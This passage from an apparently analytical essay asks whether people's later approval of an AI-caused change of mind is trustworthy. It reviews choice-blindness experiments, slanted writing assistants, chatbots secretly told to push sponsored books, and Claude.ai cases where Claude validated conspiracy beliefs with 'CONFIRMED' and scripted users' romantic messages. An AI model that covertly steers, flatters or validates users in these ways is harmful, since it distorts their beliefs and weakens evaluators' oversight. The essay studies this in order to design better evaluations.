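Twenty of the 50 showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven objected to at least one during the task. The other nine objected to none of their four but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. They may have noticed at the time and said nothing, or realized only when they thought back to answer the questionnaire. Wu argues that which of these happened makes no difference to a developer, who ends up with the same data, though it would matter to an evaluator judging Ruth's approval.

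The experiment mainly tests the second requirement, knowing what one thought before. In one way the annotators' task was easier than Ruth's, because the new page appeared less than a second after the pick, while Ruth has to remember back a week. The experiment bears on the first requirement only indirectly, because the annotators accepted a false record of their picks but nobody told them that they had changed their minds.

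### What the explanations described

Wu also sorted the 200 explanations by which response they described:

| What the explanation described | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It said that this was the wrong response | 18 | 9% |
| The response the annotator had picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

An annotator compared two responses to a question about why people call Lucifer the "morning star" and picked the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator praised this response as specific and accurate and cited the claim about brightness, which can't have been the reason for the original pick.

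Only 23% of the 182 explanations for unreported swaps described the response on the page, while 38% described the one the annotator had actually picked. As in the pension experiment, about a fifth of the explanations show that the person had taken up the content of the false option. Annotators failed to report 91% of swaps, but using that figure to estimate how often they took up the false option's content would give a far higher number than their explanations support.

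When an explanation described the original pick, Wu interprets it as implicit detection, meaning that the annotator remembered something of the choice but didn't report the swap. But annotators are paid per task, and some may have written their explanations from memory without reading the page, in which case they neither detected the swap nor accepted the false response.

The counts are also approximate. Wu used language models to sort the explanations and checked the results by hand. Wu then used a second round of language models to recheck the explanations that seemed to fit the response on the page, and moved 13 of them to another category.

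### How far the annotators resemble Ruth

This is one preprint with a small sample. Wu's 95% range for the detection rate, about 6% to 14%, treats the 200 swaps as independent, but all 18 detections came from 11 people, so the true uncertainty is larger. Wu also rules out social pressure by citing the comparison of autistic and non-autistic people, which was too small to settle the question.

The annotators had little reason to care about the responses, which were unfamiliar texts written for someone else. Their picks matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Some of this disagreement reflects noise in the dataset, since its own researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of pairs. Even so, many of the annotators' picks were probably close calls, and a person who thinks two responses are equally good loses little by defending either. Ruth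 has more reason to care about her answer, because she has lived in her city for years and has opinions about parking.

Wu points out that professional annotation software often keeps both responses on the screen, which should make a swap much easier to catch. Showing Ruth her two recorded scores would not help her in the same way, because she could compare them only with her memory.

Wu then tested how swapped picks would affect a reward model. The gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, or about 33% for a larger model. But with 10% of the labels wrong, the share of pairs the model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Developers usually check this share, so one who relied on it would probably miss the problem.

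Ordinary annotation doesn't create such errors. The developer records the pick before anyone asks for an explanation, so the record stays correct even if the annotator misses a swap on the next page. Wu's result shows that annotators would be bad at catching errors that entered the record in other ways, such as through a software bug. An evaluator who keeps Ruth's scores on file has the same reason to check them without relying on her to object.

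Evaluators can't easily avoid this problem by replacing human approval with a language model's. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had picked the response they had rejected, nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But when Wu reported a model's pick correctly and then said that the other response was much better, the typical model agreed in 91% of cases, so its approval depended heavily on how someone asked.

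### Writing with a slanted assistant

Ruth is more likely to have trouble with the third requirement, knowing what changed her mind, since nobody falsified her answers. The early evidence on this comes from writing assistants, which suggest how a sentence might continue as someone types it.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad. They could accept its suggestions word by word or ignore them, and they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves.

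In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Both effects were small (*d* = 0.22 and 0.19).

People mostly failed to notice the slant. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. Yet only 10% of the people who shared that side's view disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who held the opposite view. Some of the others may have thought the suggestions were reasonable but not balanced, but they couldn't say so because the question combined the two.

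Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. About 34% of those who already agreed with the assistant said yes, compared with about 20% of those who didn't. This is odd, because the second group had more room to change. Perhaps people find it easier to credit an assistant with improving their case than with changing their mind.

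Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they missed its slant, because everyone saw slanted suggestions but not everyone changed their mind. The share of people who said social media was good rose by ten percentage points, which could have happened if the assistant had changed only one answer in ten. Most people who denied being influenced may therefore have been right, at least about their opinions. As with the stockings, the result shows an effect on the group but not which individuals were mistaken.

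The experiment also accidentally tested the second requirement. The researchers waited until after the task to ask people what they had thought beforehand, because stating an opinion first might have committed people to it. Since the researchers had assigned the assistants at random, the groups should have given similar answers. But the assistants had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, presumably towards the side each assistant argued for.

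Each assistant had moved people's current opinions by about 20% of a standard deviation. Their memories of what they used to think therefore shifted by between a third and two-thirds as much, depending on which groups the 14% compares. If the same happened to Ruth, she would remember moving between 11 and 23 points instead of 35. This estimate is rough because the writers had stated their current opinion shortly before recalling their earlier one, and some may have adjusted the earlier one to look consistent.

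### Does a warning help?

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who used an assistant that favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing and shifted less than those who used the assistant, so the arguments can't explain the whole effect. If something similar happens in conversations, Ruth could be right that the figures on rents influenced her and still leave out part of the cause.

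In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks beforehand to compare with their later answers. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who used a slanted assistant moved towards its position, and people who wrote alone didn't.

The participants were about as unsuspecting as those in 2023. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most also denied that it had influenced their thinking. The average shift of half a point is bigger than in the earlier study, but it could come from a quarter of the people moving by two points each, so it is unclear how many of the denials were false.

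The researchers warned some people about the slant before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinion. This suggests that Ruth may support the policy just as much after an evaluator tells her about the property developer's instructions. She might then say she is glad her view changed, but she would be judging the change with an opinion those instructions still influenced. An informed person's approval deserves more weight than an uninformed person's, even though being informed doesn't undo the influence.

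Other warnings have worked better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment from December 2025 and January 2026 in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about economic policy. Some were warned beforehand that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the political party they opposed, and it persuaded them less. A warning that names a rival party may put people on guard more than one that only mentions bias. People may also find it easier to resist a chatbot that is openly arguing than an assistant that finishes their sentences.

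Greater resistance after the warning doesn't show better judgment, however. ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and to argue for the view most economists hold, so the people who held out were probably rejecting some sound arguments. If the researcher makes Ruth suspicious of the chatbot, she may disown a change she had good reason to make.

### Whose idea was it?

Ruth can say what changed her mind only if she also remembers which ideas came from the chatbot and which were her own. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of memory after about a week, the same delay as in Ruth's case.

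In one study, 184 people worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, they came up with five ideas of a few words each, then wrote a sentence about every idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot, whose text they had to paste in. A person might therefore write a sentence about the chatbot's idea, or use the chatbot to write a sentence about their own.

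A week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with the chatbot's help, and then whether they had come up with the sentence itself alone or with its help. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often participants were right.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
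|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Person | 38% | 79% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

The second row is closest to Ruth's situation. People who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words claimed it as their own about 62% of the time. Ruth did something similar when she explained the case for apartment blocks to the public meeting. A week later, she may think she worked out the point about rents herself and that the chatbot only helped her see it.

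People also made the opposite mistake, crediting the chatbot with their own idea 36% of the time when it had written the idea up. They may have made both mistakes because they assumed that whoever wrote a sentence also had the idea. During the test they saw only the sentences, not the original ideas, and more than half said they had relied on features such as the writing style.

People who had written up a chatbot's idea rated their confidence about where it came from at about 80 out of 100, and they were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. So asking Ruth how sure she is that the idea was hers wouldn't help much.

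These percentages probably overstate the problem for Ruth. Zindulka and colleagues had people produce 40 ideas in a little over an hour, on problems chosen to avoid strong feelings, while Ruth had one conversation about a question that mattered to her. She may remember when an argument struck her. But to meet the third requirement, she has to know both where the argument came from and whether it was the one that persuaded her.

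### Approval and regret in everyday use

In these experiments, researchers chose the tasks and often hid the slant. Ordinary users turn to chatbots for their own reasons, and some rate the answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues searched conversations for signs of distortion and also looked at such ratings from Claude.ai.

They distinguish the potential for disempowerment from actual disempowerment. A conversation has the potential if it could lead someone to a false picture of reality, or if the person hands over moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI system. In some of the severe cases, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to agree with users who believed there were elaborate plots against them. In others, it wrote a user's romantic messages for 50 to 100 exchanges and specified how many hours to wait before replying.

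Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In the feedback data, users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average, so they were apparently pleased with some of the conversations that would most worry an evaluator.

This bears on the fourth requirement. Someone who believes that her colleagues are spying on her will rate a chatbot highly for agreeing, so her rating provides no information beyond the belief itself. But a thumbs up is a poor substitute for an endorsement report, because it rates an answer before the person has lived with the consequences, and the people who give ratings may be unusual. Claude also most often risked distorting beliefs by validating what users already thought, so many of these ratings may reflect an old belief rather than a change caused by the AI.

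Ratings were lower where users expressed regret. Some people had sent messages drafted by Claude and later wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users show that people don't automatically come to approve of whatever an AI system has led them to do, although the experiments on dissonance might suggest they would. A message has consequences that can prompt second thoughts, such as an angry reply. Ruth's opinion about apartment blocks may never cause her any trouble, and if the blocks are built, it will be years before she can see whether rents fall.

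People can also object to something an AI system did and still approve of the result. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI assistance. Other people read the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. They saw the AI-assisted writers as more opinionated, competent and privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions when they learned of them, but still preferred the AI-assisted text. When the researchers trained reward models to reduce the distortions people disliked, users became less willing to accept the text.

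The writers were judging a paragraph rather than a change in their own views, so this tests the fourth requirement only indirectly. But they preferred the text even though they knew about the distortions, so ignorance can't explain their approval. They seem to have decided that the text was good enough overall to accept the distortions. Ruth's "I'm glad" might be a similar judgment of the whole conversation, and an evaluator who asked no further questions wouldn't learn that she disliked how the chatbot kept bringing up her neighbours.

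### Approving of a change that never happened

None of the studies reported here measured whether people approve of a change in their beliefs that never happened. Wu came closest to convincing people of such a change, but gave annotators a false account of only a single choice, and they had no earlier opinion for that account to replace. People who used slanted assistants may have misjudged what influenced them or how much their views had changed, but as a group their views did change.

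People can claim work they never did. Zindulka and colleagues added sentences to the memory test that dealt with problems the participants had worked on but proposed solutions they had never seen, such as genetically modified kelp with an invented brand name. Participants wrongly said they remembered working on 39% of these, although nobody had told them the sentences were theirs. This bears on the first requirement because it shows that people can remember thinking that never took place. But participants were only recognising sentences, and nobody asked whether they were glad to have had the ideas.

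Wu's 91% is the share of false picks that annotators left uncorrected. It doesn't measure how often people who accepted a false change would welcome it. If Ruth came to believe that she had turned against the apartment blocks, she might wish that the chatbot hadn't talked her out of a good policy.

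## Does the evidence show that later approval is unreliable?

No experiment has shown people approving of a change in their beliefs that never happened, so anyone who wants to discount Ruth's approval has to argue from experiments on other things. The argument has four premises, the last of which should follow from the others:

1. People often accept and defend positions they did not take.
2. What they then say looks like what people say about positions they really took.
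3. Changes caused by an AI system resemble these cases in the respects that matter.
4. So a person is nearly as likely to approve of a change she would not stand behind as of one she would.

If these are right, Ruth's approval is weak evidence that she endorses the change. To endorse it, she would have to still approve after learning what she used to think, what the chatbot did and who was paying for it.

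The argument doesn't show that Ruth is wrong to be glad, because weak evidence for a claim isn't evidence against it. If a smoke alarm rings every hour regardless of whether there is a fire, its ringing is no reason to think there is one, but it is also no reason to think there isn't.

### What acceptance is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report supports a claim. It is the probability that someone gives the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they give it if the claim is false. An evaluator who hears the report should multiply the odds she started with by this ratio:

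$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{report if true})}{P(\text{report if false})}$$

Suppose an evaluator shows someone a record of a choice and thinks it is as likely to be right as wrong. The person accepts it. In the cursor experiment by Vogel and colleagues, people accepted 98.4% of the faces they had really chosen and 77% of the swapped ones, so the ratio is

$$\frac{98.4}{77} \approx 1.28$$

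The odds rise from even to 1.28 to 1, a probability of 56%, so the evaluator is only six percentage points more confident in the record.

Many choice blindness experiments report how many false records people accepted but not how many true ones they rejected. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) measured both in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Shortly before the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election, 3,106 people completed their web survey. They rated 12 political statements and then saw four of their answers again. For most participants, the program had moved two of the four just across the middle of the scale. The program then asked them how confident they were in each answer and whether they would like to change it. Participants wanted to change 45% of the altered answers and about 7% of the real ones.

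| | True records accepted | False records accepted | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Vogel and colleagues | 98.4% | 77% | 1.28 | 56% |
| Political opinions, Rieznik and colleagues | 93% | 55% | 1.69 | 63% |
| Political opinions, Strandberg and colleagues | 100% (assumed) | 51.6% | 1.94 | 66% |
| Election survey, Hall and colleagues | 100% (assumed) | 78% | 1.28 | 56% |
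| Chatbot responses, Wu | 100% (assumed) | 91% | 1.10 | 52% |

The last three rows assume that people accepted every true record. They may have rejected some, so acceptance was probably less informative than these rows suggest.

Rejection is much more informative than approval. People in the cursor experiment rejected 23% of the swapped faces but only 1.6% of the real ones, a ratio of about 14. If the evaluator starts from even odds that the record is wrong, hearing "that isn't what I chose" raises the chance to 93%, or to 87% with the Argentine figures.

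This holds only if nothing about the process felt wrong. When the program forced the cursor off course, people rejected 73% of the faces they hadn't wanted and 59% of those they had. The ratio of these rates falls to about 1.2, so a rejection raises the probability that a face was unwanted from 50% to only 55%. If Ruth disowns her new view after a pushy conversation, an evaluator can't tell whether she is objecting to the view or to the pushing.

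Even when the ratio is close to 1, a whole group's answers can be useful. If an evaluator read 100 people their real choices, she would expect about two rejections. If all the records were wrong, she would expect about 23. She could easily tell these cases apart, although each acceptance would give her almost no information. Asking Ruth the same question 100 times wouldn't work, because the same mistaken memory would affect every answer.

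### From accepting to approving

These figures only illustrate how approval might work, because accepting a record isn't the same as being glad about it. To calculate the ratio for approval, an evaluator would need to know how often people say they are glad about changes they would stand behind, and how often they say so about changes they wouldn't. None of these experiments measured either rate.

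Approval could turn out to be quite informative. If 60% of people say they are glad about a change they would stand behind, and 20% say so about one they wouldn't, the ratio is 3, and approval raises the chance that someone would stand behind the change from 50% to 75%. If the figures are 90% and 85%, the ratio is 1.06, and approval raises that chance only from 50% to 51%, even though more people approve.

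The ratio could even fall below 1. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or actions. Suppose reassuring chatbots win more approval and also do more harm, so that people approve of 90% of the changes they wouldn't stand behind and 80% of the ones they would. Approval would then lower the evaluator's confidence from 50% to 47%. But a thumbs up isn't an endorsement report, so this is only a possibility.

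### Opinions that are hard to swap

The experiments support the claim that people often accept positions they did not take, as long as they don't feel strongly about them. Rieznik and colleagues found that people caught about 25% of the alterations to mild opinions, and that the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for the strongest opinions. They conclude that it is almost impossible to trick someone who agrees very strongly.

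That goes a little too far, because, as in the park survey, people with strong opinions also had a bigger change to notice.

A comparison between the two camps is more convincing. Supporters of the governing party caught more alterations to statements about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters caught more on government corruption. Each camp was better at detecting changes on the issues central to its politics. Both camps saw the same statements, so the wording can't explain the difference.

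At the end of the survey, the program falsely told participants that a complex algorithm had placed them closer to the candidate they didn't intend to vote for. Of those who had seen altered answers, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could be due to chance. In a face-to-face version with 56 people in Buenos Aires, nobody who had named a candidate switched, although they had left 60% of the altered answers they discussed uncorrected.

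In the Swedish election experiment, by contrast, voting intentions changed a lot. Part of the difference may come from the measurements, because the Swedish researchers used a 100-point line, which can record small shifts, while the Argentine researchers asked only for a candidate. But the Argentine result shows that people can accept false details without accepting the conclusion they point to. Ruth could leave a misread score uncorrected and still refuse to say she was glad that a chatbot had turned her against the apartment blocks.

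*Depolarizing American voters* draws nearly the opposite lesson, that even deeply held beliefs can be flexible. But its false feedback flattered people by making them look open-minded, and the paper says they might have reacted differently if told they were "wishy-washy". This matters for approval because a researcher can describe the same change either way. Ruth may be much happier to hear that she kept an open mind about housing than that a chatbot persuaded her to change her mind.

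### Telling mistaken reports from genuine ones

In experiments with faces, people who defended a swapped choice sounded much like people who defended a real one. Wu found that when annotators didn't report a swap, their explanations were no different in length or timing from their explanations of real choices.

However, Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident in the altered answers they had let stand than in their real ones. Of the 816 people who let both altered answers stand, 60% were less confident in both than in either of their real answers, compared with about 17% expected by chance. This partly reflects the method, because the altered answers were always near the middle of the scale, where people tend to be less sure of themselves. Among answers equally close to the middle, average confidence was 74 out of 100 for the altered answers and 80 for the real ones.

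Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that people detect the deception unconsciously. But some may have had a conscious doubt and not thought it worth acting on. Either way, a six-point gap in a group average is too small to use for judging one person. If Ruth rates her confidence at 74, an evaluator can't conclude that something is wrong.

The content of an explanation can reveal more than whether the person objected, as when Wu's annotators described the response they had really picked. But this doesn't improve the likelihood ratio for someone who records only objections, because an annotator who remembers her real choice but doesn't challenge the false one is still recorded as not objecting.

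The frequency of mistaken reports also matters. Perfect forgeries wouldn't make banknotes worthless if only one note in a million were forged. Even if Ruth would sound the same whether or not she had lost track of what happened to her, that is a serious problem only if people in her position often lose track.

### Ruth knows that she had a conversation

The argument is weakest where it compares a chatbot's user to someone holding a swapped photograph. The photograph trick works because the person does not notice the swap, whereas Ruth knows that she talked to a chatbot, heard its arguments and changed her view.

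Ruth may not know how the chatbot was influencing her. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a definition in which influence is covert to the degree that a person is unaware of the specific ways an AI system is trying to change her. By this definition, a chatbot can covertly influence someone even if she remembers the conversation clearly.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on how often people notice such influence. In total, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a large catalogue, in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked a sponsored book. Of those who talked to a chatbot, 26.8% did so when it merely displayed the sponsored books first,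 and 61.2% when it was instructed to persuade people to choose them.

Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade said they had noticed any bias. When it also had instructions to hide its intentions, 14.6% did, though it then persuaded fewer people (40.7%). All of them knew they had talked to a chatbot about books, but most didn't realise that it was favouring some of the books.

People are more suspicious when the subject is politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people rated their agreement that their conversation partner had been trying to influence their opinion of a policy, and the average was 4.87 on a scale from 1 to 7. This average presumably includes people who had been warned, since the study found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion.

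Knowing about the influence doesn't always weaken it. Salvi and colleagues warned another group that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% still picked a promoted book, which was not significantly fewer than in the group without a warning. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots instructed to take the user's side in a personal matter.

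Secret steering by a chatbot is fairly similar to choice blindness, but there is little resemblance when the chatbot openly argues for a position and the person can check its claims. Ruth's case could be of either kind, depending on whether a developer had given the chatbot hidden instructions. An evaluator who applied the laboratory figures to both kinds would be too suspicious of the open argument.

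### Keeping the book

Salvi and colleagues also came close to testing whether people approve equally of choices they would and wouldn't stand behind. After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups didn't differ significantly. People whom the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as people who had used the search page. So an evaluator who knew that someone had kept a book could infer almost nothing about whether a chatbot had steered that person towards it.

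The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot only displayed sponsored books first, and by 1.2 points in the group with the search page. If about 35% had kept their book before the reveal, a fall of five points means roughly one in seven of them gave it up.

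Some of the people who kept their book had chosen one that nobody was promoting, so they had less to reconsider. Suppose that in the group where 61% picked a sponsored book, people kept both kinds equally often, and only those with sponsored books changed their minds. About 21 people in every 100 would then have kept a sponsored book, and five of them would have given it up. More than three-quarters of the people who kept a sponsored book would therefore still have wanted it after learning the truth.

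The same numbers can make approval look very informative. Of every 100 people, about 30 kept their book once they knew everything. If nobody switched from the dollar to the book, all 30 had also kept it before. Of the other 70, only five had. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{30/30}{5/70} = 14$$

which would raise even odds to 93%. So keeping the book was almost useless as a sign of whether a chatbot had steered the person, but a good sign of whether she would keep the book when she found out. The argument against approval treats these as nearly the same question, and in this experiment they weren't.

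There are good reasons not to apply the 14 to Ruth. Most of the 70 preferred a dollar, which made them easy to tell apart from people who wanted the book. The two decisions were also close together, so people may have stuck with their first answer to be consistent. Most importantly, as with the slanted writing assistants, learning about the influence may not undo it, so a person may still want the book only because the chatbot praised it. Whether Ruth's informed approval shows that she stands behind the change depends on whether she must judge it free of its influence, and we can't answer that question with a shopping experiment.

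### Approval as a present stance

Ruth might reply that when she says she is glad, she is taking a position, much like someone who says "I'm with the strikers". If she makes no claim about the past, experiments showing that people get the past wrong can't be evidence against what she says.

This reply works if Ruth means only that the policy is a good idea, because a false origin doesn't make a present opinion false. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people who had accepted a reversed answer often still took the new side a week later, and they were presumably telling the truth about what they then thought. But if this is all Ruth means by "I'm glad", she is only repeating her score of 65.

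If she means she is glad she changed, the reply partly works. She can prefer supporting the apartment blocks to opposing them without remembering anything about last week. But if she remembers moving only 10 points, she is approving of a smaller change than the one that occurred.

The reply fails if Ruth means that she approves of how the chatbot changed her. Her approval then depends on what the chatbot did, and she can be wrong about that even if she is sincere. Most of the people the chatbot pushed towards sponsored books would have been wrong to praise it for neutral advice.

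Even knowing the facts might not make Ruth's later approval reliable. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) considers a hypothetical AI system that influences what its users count as manipulation, so that they come to see hidden influence, or attempts to make them err, as legitimate persuasion. Suppose Ruth's chatbot had convinced her that everyone who argues about housing hides who is paying them, and that there is nothing wrong with this. She could read the developer's instructions and still approve, but she would be judging by a standard the chatbot had given her.

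Disapproval can also have a false origin. When the cursor went to the wrong place and people rejected the face they had wanted, they were later less likely to choose it again. Vogel and colleagues estimated that the odds fell by a factor of 2.59, with a wide range of uncertainty (1.11 to 6.05). If a suspicious researcher led Ruth to disown her new view, she might sincerely oppose the apartment blocks a week later. Anyone who defers to whatever view she currently holds would have to accept that opposition too.

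Still, the reply gives an evaluator a good reason not to try to correct Ruth's view. It is her opinion now, and she is entitled to vote on it. But the evaluator also has to decide whether the chatbot should keep talking to thousands of other people, and Ruth's view is one piece of evidence among others for that decision.

### Teachers and friends

Suppose Ruth had changed her mind in an evening class on city planning, or over dinner with a friend. She could still misremember her old view, credit the wrong argument, or decide that the change was for the best because she had already defended it in public. If these possibilities make her approval of the chatbot weak evidence, they also make her approval of the class weak evidence. The argument therefore seems too broad, since it would discredit education along with manipulation.

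The best answer is to accept that the evidence applies to the class too. It makes all such reports weaker but not worthless, and people's trust in good teaching never depended mainly on how glad the students were. An evaluator can read the syllabus, check whether the teacher presented both sides and see whether the figures were right. If these checks make her 90% confident that Ruth would stand behind what she learned, Ruth's gladness, with a likelihood ratio of 1.28, raises this to 92%. If Ruth is equally glad about what she learned from a chatbot with secret instructions from a property developer, and the evaluator starts out only 20% confident, the same ratio raises this to 24%.

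The evaluator can also check for consent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of someone who asks a recommender system to influence her to learn more mathematics. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as harmful in itself, since children appropriately defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to defer to others. They object only when it distorts people's beliefs, judgments or actions, and a teacher can also distort these. If Ruth had asked for the best case against her own view and received an accurate one, the evaluator could start with high confidence before hearing whether she was glad.

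These checks won't always produce agreement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Two evaluators could read the same transcript and start with estimates of 20% and 60%. With a likelihood ratio of 1.28, Ruth's approval would raise their estimates to 24% and 66%, leaving them about as far apart as before.

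In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people liked the AI system's advice better than human advice, but neither kind changed what they did when a real reward was at stake. How much someone likes an adviser, whether a chatbot or a friend, can therefore be a poor guide to how the advice affected her.

One reason to give approval of a chatbot less weight than approval of a teacher is that developers can train a chatbot on what people say afterwards, as in the example of Alice, whose assistant learned to soothe her instead of helping her eat well. Training that rewards a system whenever users say they are glad will favour whatever produces that answer, including methods that work on people who wouldn't stand behind the change. The likelihood ratio would then move towards 1. A popular teacher also has some incentive to seek approval, but she can't refine her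 lesson on a million students before teaching Ruth.

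## Ways to test whether an approval report carries information

To judge how informative Ruth's approval is, an evaluator can ask for it in a way that avoids some of the known errors, and measure how readily people in Ruth's position approve of a change that never happened.

### Precautions when asking

The experiments on choice blindness, memory and persuasion suggest six precautions:

| Precaution | Error it addresses | Evidence so far |
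|---|---|---|
| Record the person's view before the conversation | Misremembering the old view | Standard practice in studies of opinion change |
| Show them that record before asking whether they approve | Approving of a smaller or larger change than the real one | Only a proposal |
| Ask whether they approve before asking why | Talking oneself into approval | Giving reasons seems to strengthen false opinions, but the order is untested for approval |
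| Say that the record may be wrong, and offer a correction button | Noticing a mistake and keeping quiet | Tested with false records, but not with approval |
| Record how strong the view is and how confident the person is | Treating mild and firm views alike | Strong views predict who corrects a false record |
| Include people who never had the conversation | Crediting the chatbot with a change that would have happened anyway | Standard for opinions, but only a proposal for approval |

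A researcher recorded Ruth's answer of 30 before she opened the chatbot. Stating a view can commit a person to it, so the researcher should ask well in advance and include questions on other topics. Strandberg and colleagues asked about 12 policies and went over only four of the answers with each participant.

When the researcher visits, she could ask Ruth where she thinks she started, then show her the recorded 30, and only then ask whether she is glad of the change. If Ruth guesses 55, the researcher learns how inaccurate Ruth's memory is, and Ruth can judge the full 35-point change instead of the 10-point one she remembers. To test whether seeing the record affects approval, the researcher could show it to a random half of the participants and compare approval rates between the two halves.

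People who are shown a record may accept it even if it is wrong, but a correction button helps. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) had 118 people explain six of their political opinions, three of which a tablet had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Each answer had a button for changing it, and the experimenter pointed this out to anyone who seemed uneasy. People corrected 58.4% of the false answers. Their corrections were on average 9.4 points from the original answers on a 100-point scale, so people who object to a record can often restore it fairly accurately, at least after a few minutes.

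The reasons people gave for their corrections are more worrying. They said they had misread the question or the scale about 37% of the time, blamed the equipment about 34% of the time, and said they had changed their minds about the issue the other 29%. Those who said they had changed their minds seem to have accepted the false answer as their own earlier view, and so believed in a change that never happened. Some may have said it only to avoid accusing anyone of a mistake. The researchers also didn't ask whether they were glad to have changed.

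Ruth needs two buttons, one for "I never said that" and one for "I no longer think that". With only one button, an evaluator couldn't distinguish someone who remembers her old view from someone who has accepted a false account of it.

It is less clear how much a warning helps. Marchant and colleagues describe an experiment by Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), who warned participants that errors might occur in an eyewitness identification procedure. Giving the warning before rather than after the false result made no significant difference to how many people detected it. In the online experiment with faces, by contrast, people told to look out for swaps missed less than half as many as people who didn't know about them. A general remark that mistakes are possible may be too easy to ignore, so asking Ruth to check each number is probably better.

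*Restoring sight in choice blindness* recommends making it no harder for participants to report a mismatch than to keep quiet. Ruth could be required to click either "right" or "wrong" next to each score before continuing. This would probably cause few false alarms. In Marchant and colleagues' first experiment, which had a similar button, every group rejected fewer than 5% of the faces they had really chosen.

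The evaluator should also know how firmly Ruth held her view, and the best guide may be how far her original score was from the middle of the scale. In the 2019 experiment, people also rated how important each issue was to them and how confident they were about it, but these ratings added little to that distance in predicting who would correct a false answer. Confidence did help predict corrections in the 2018 experiments, so it is still worth asking about. The evaluator could then report approval separately for people who started with mild views and people who started with strong ones.

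Finally, an evaluator could ask a comparison group who never talked to the chatbot whether they are glad about changes in their own answers. People do change their answers without a chatbot, and in the 2018 experiments some of the unaltered answers crossed the midpoint within a week. If the comparison group approves as often as people who moved equally far after talking to the chatbot, approval probably depends little on what the chatbot did. This test requires no deception, but it can't show whether people would approve of a change that never happened.

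### Planted changes

A researcher could test whether an approval report carries information by using a planted change, in which she tells a participant that he has changed in a way he hasn't and asks whether he approves. Choice blindness researchers have worked out how to alter people's answers without their noticing, but asking people whether they approve of the apparent change is still only a proposal.

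Suppose Ruth also talked to the chatbot about whether buses should be free, and the conversation didn't change her mind. She scored 64 before it and 65 a week later. The researcher tells her that she went from 30 to 65 and asks whether she is glad of the change. Only the starting score is false, so Ruth can answer without losing track of what she thinks now.

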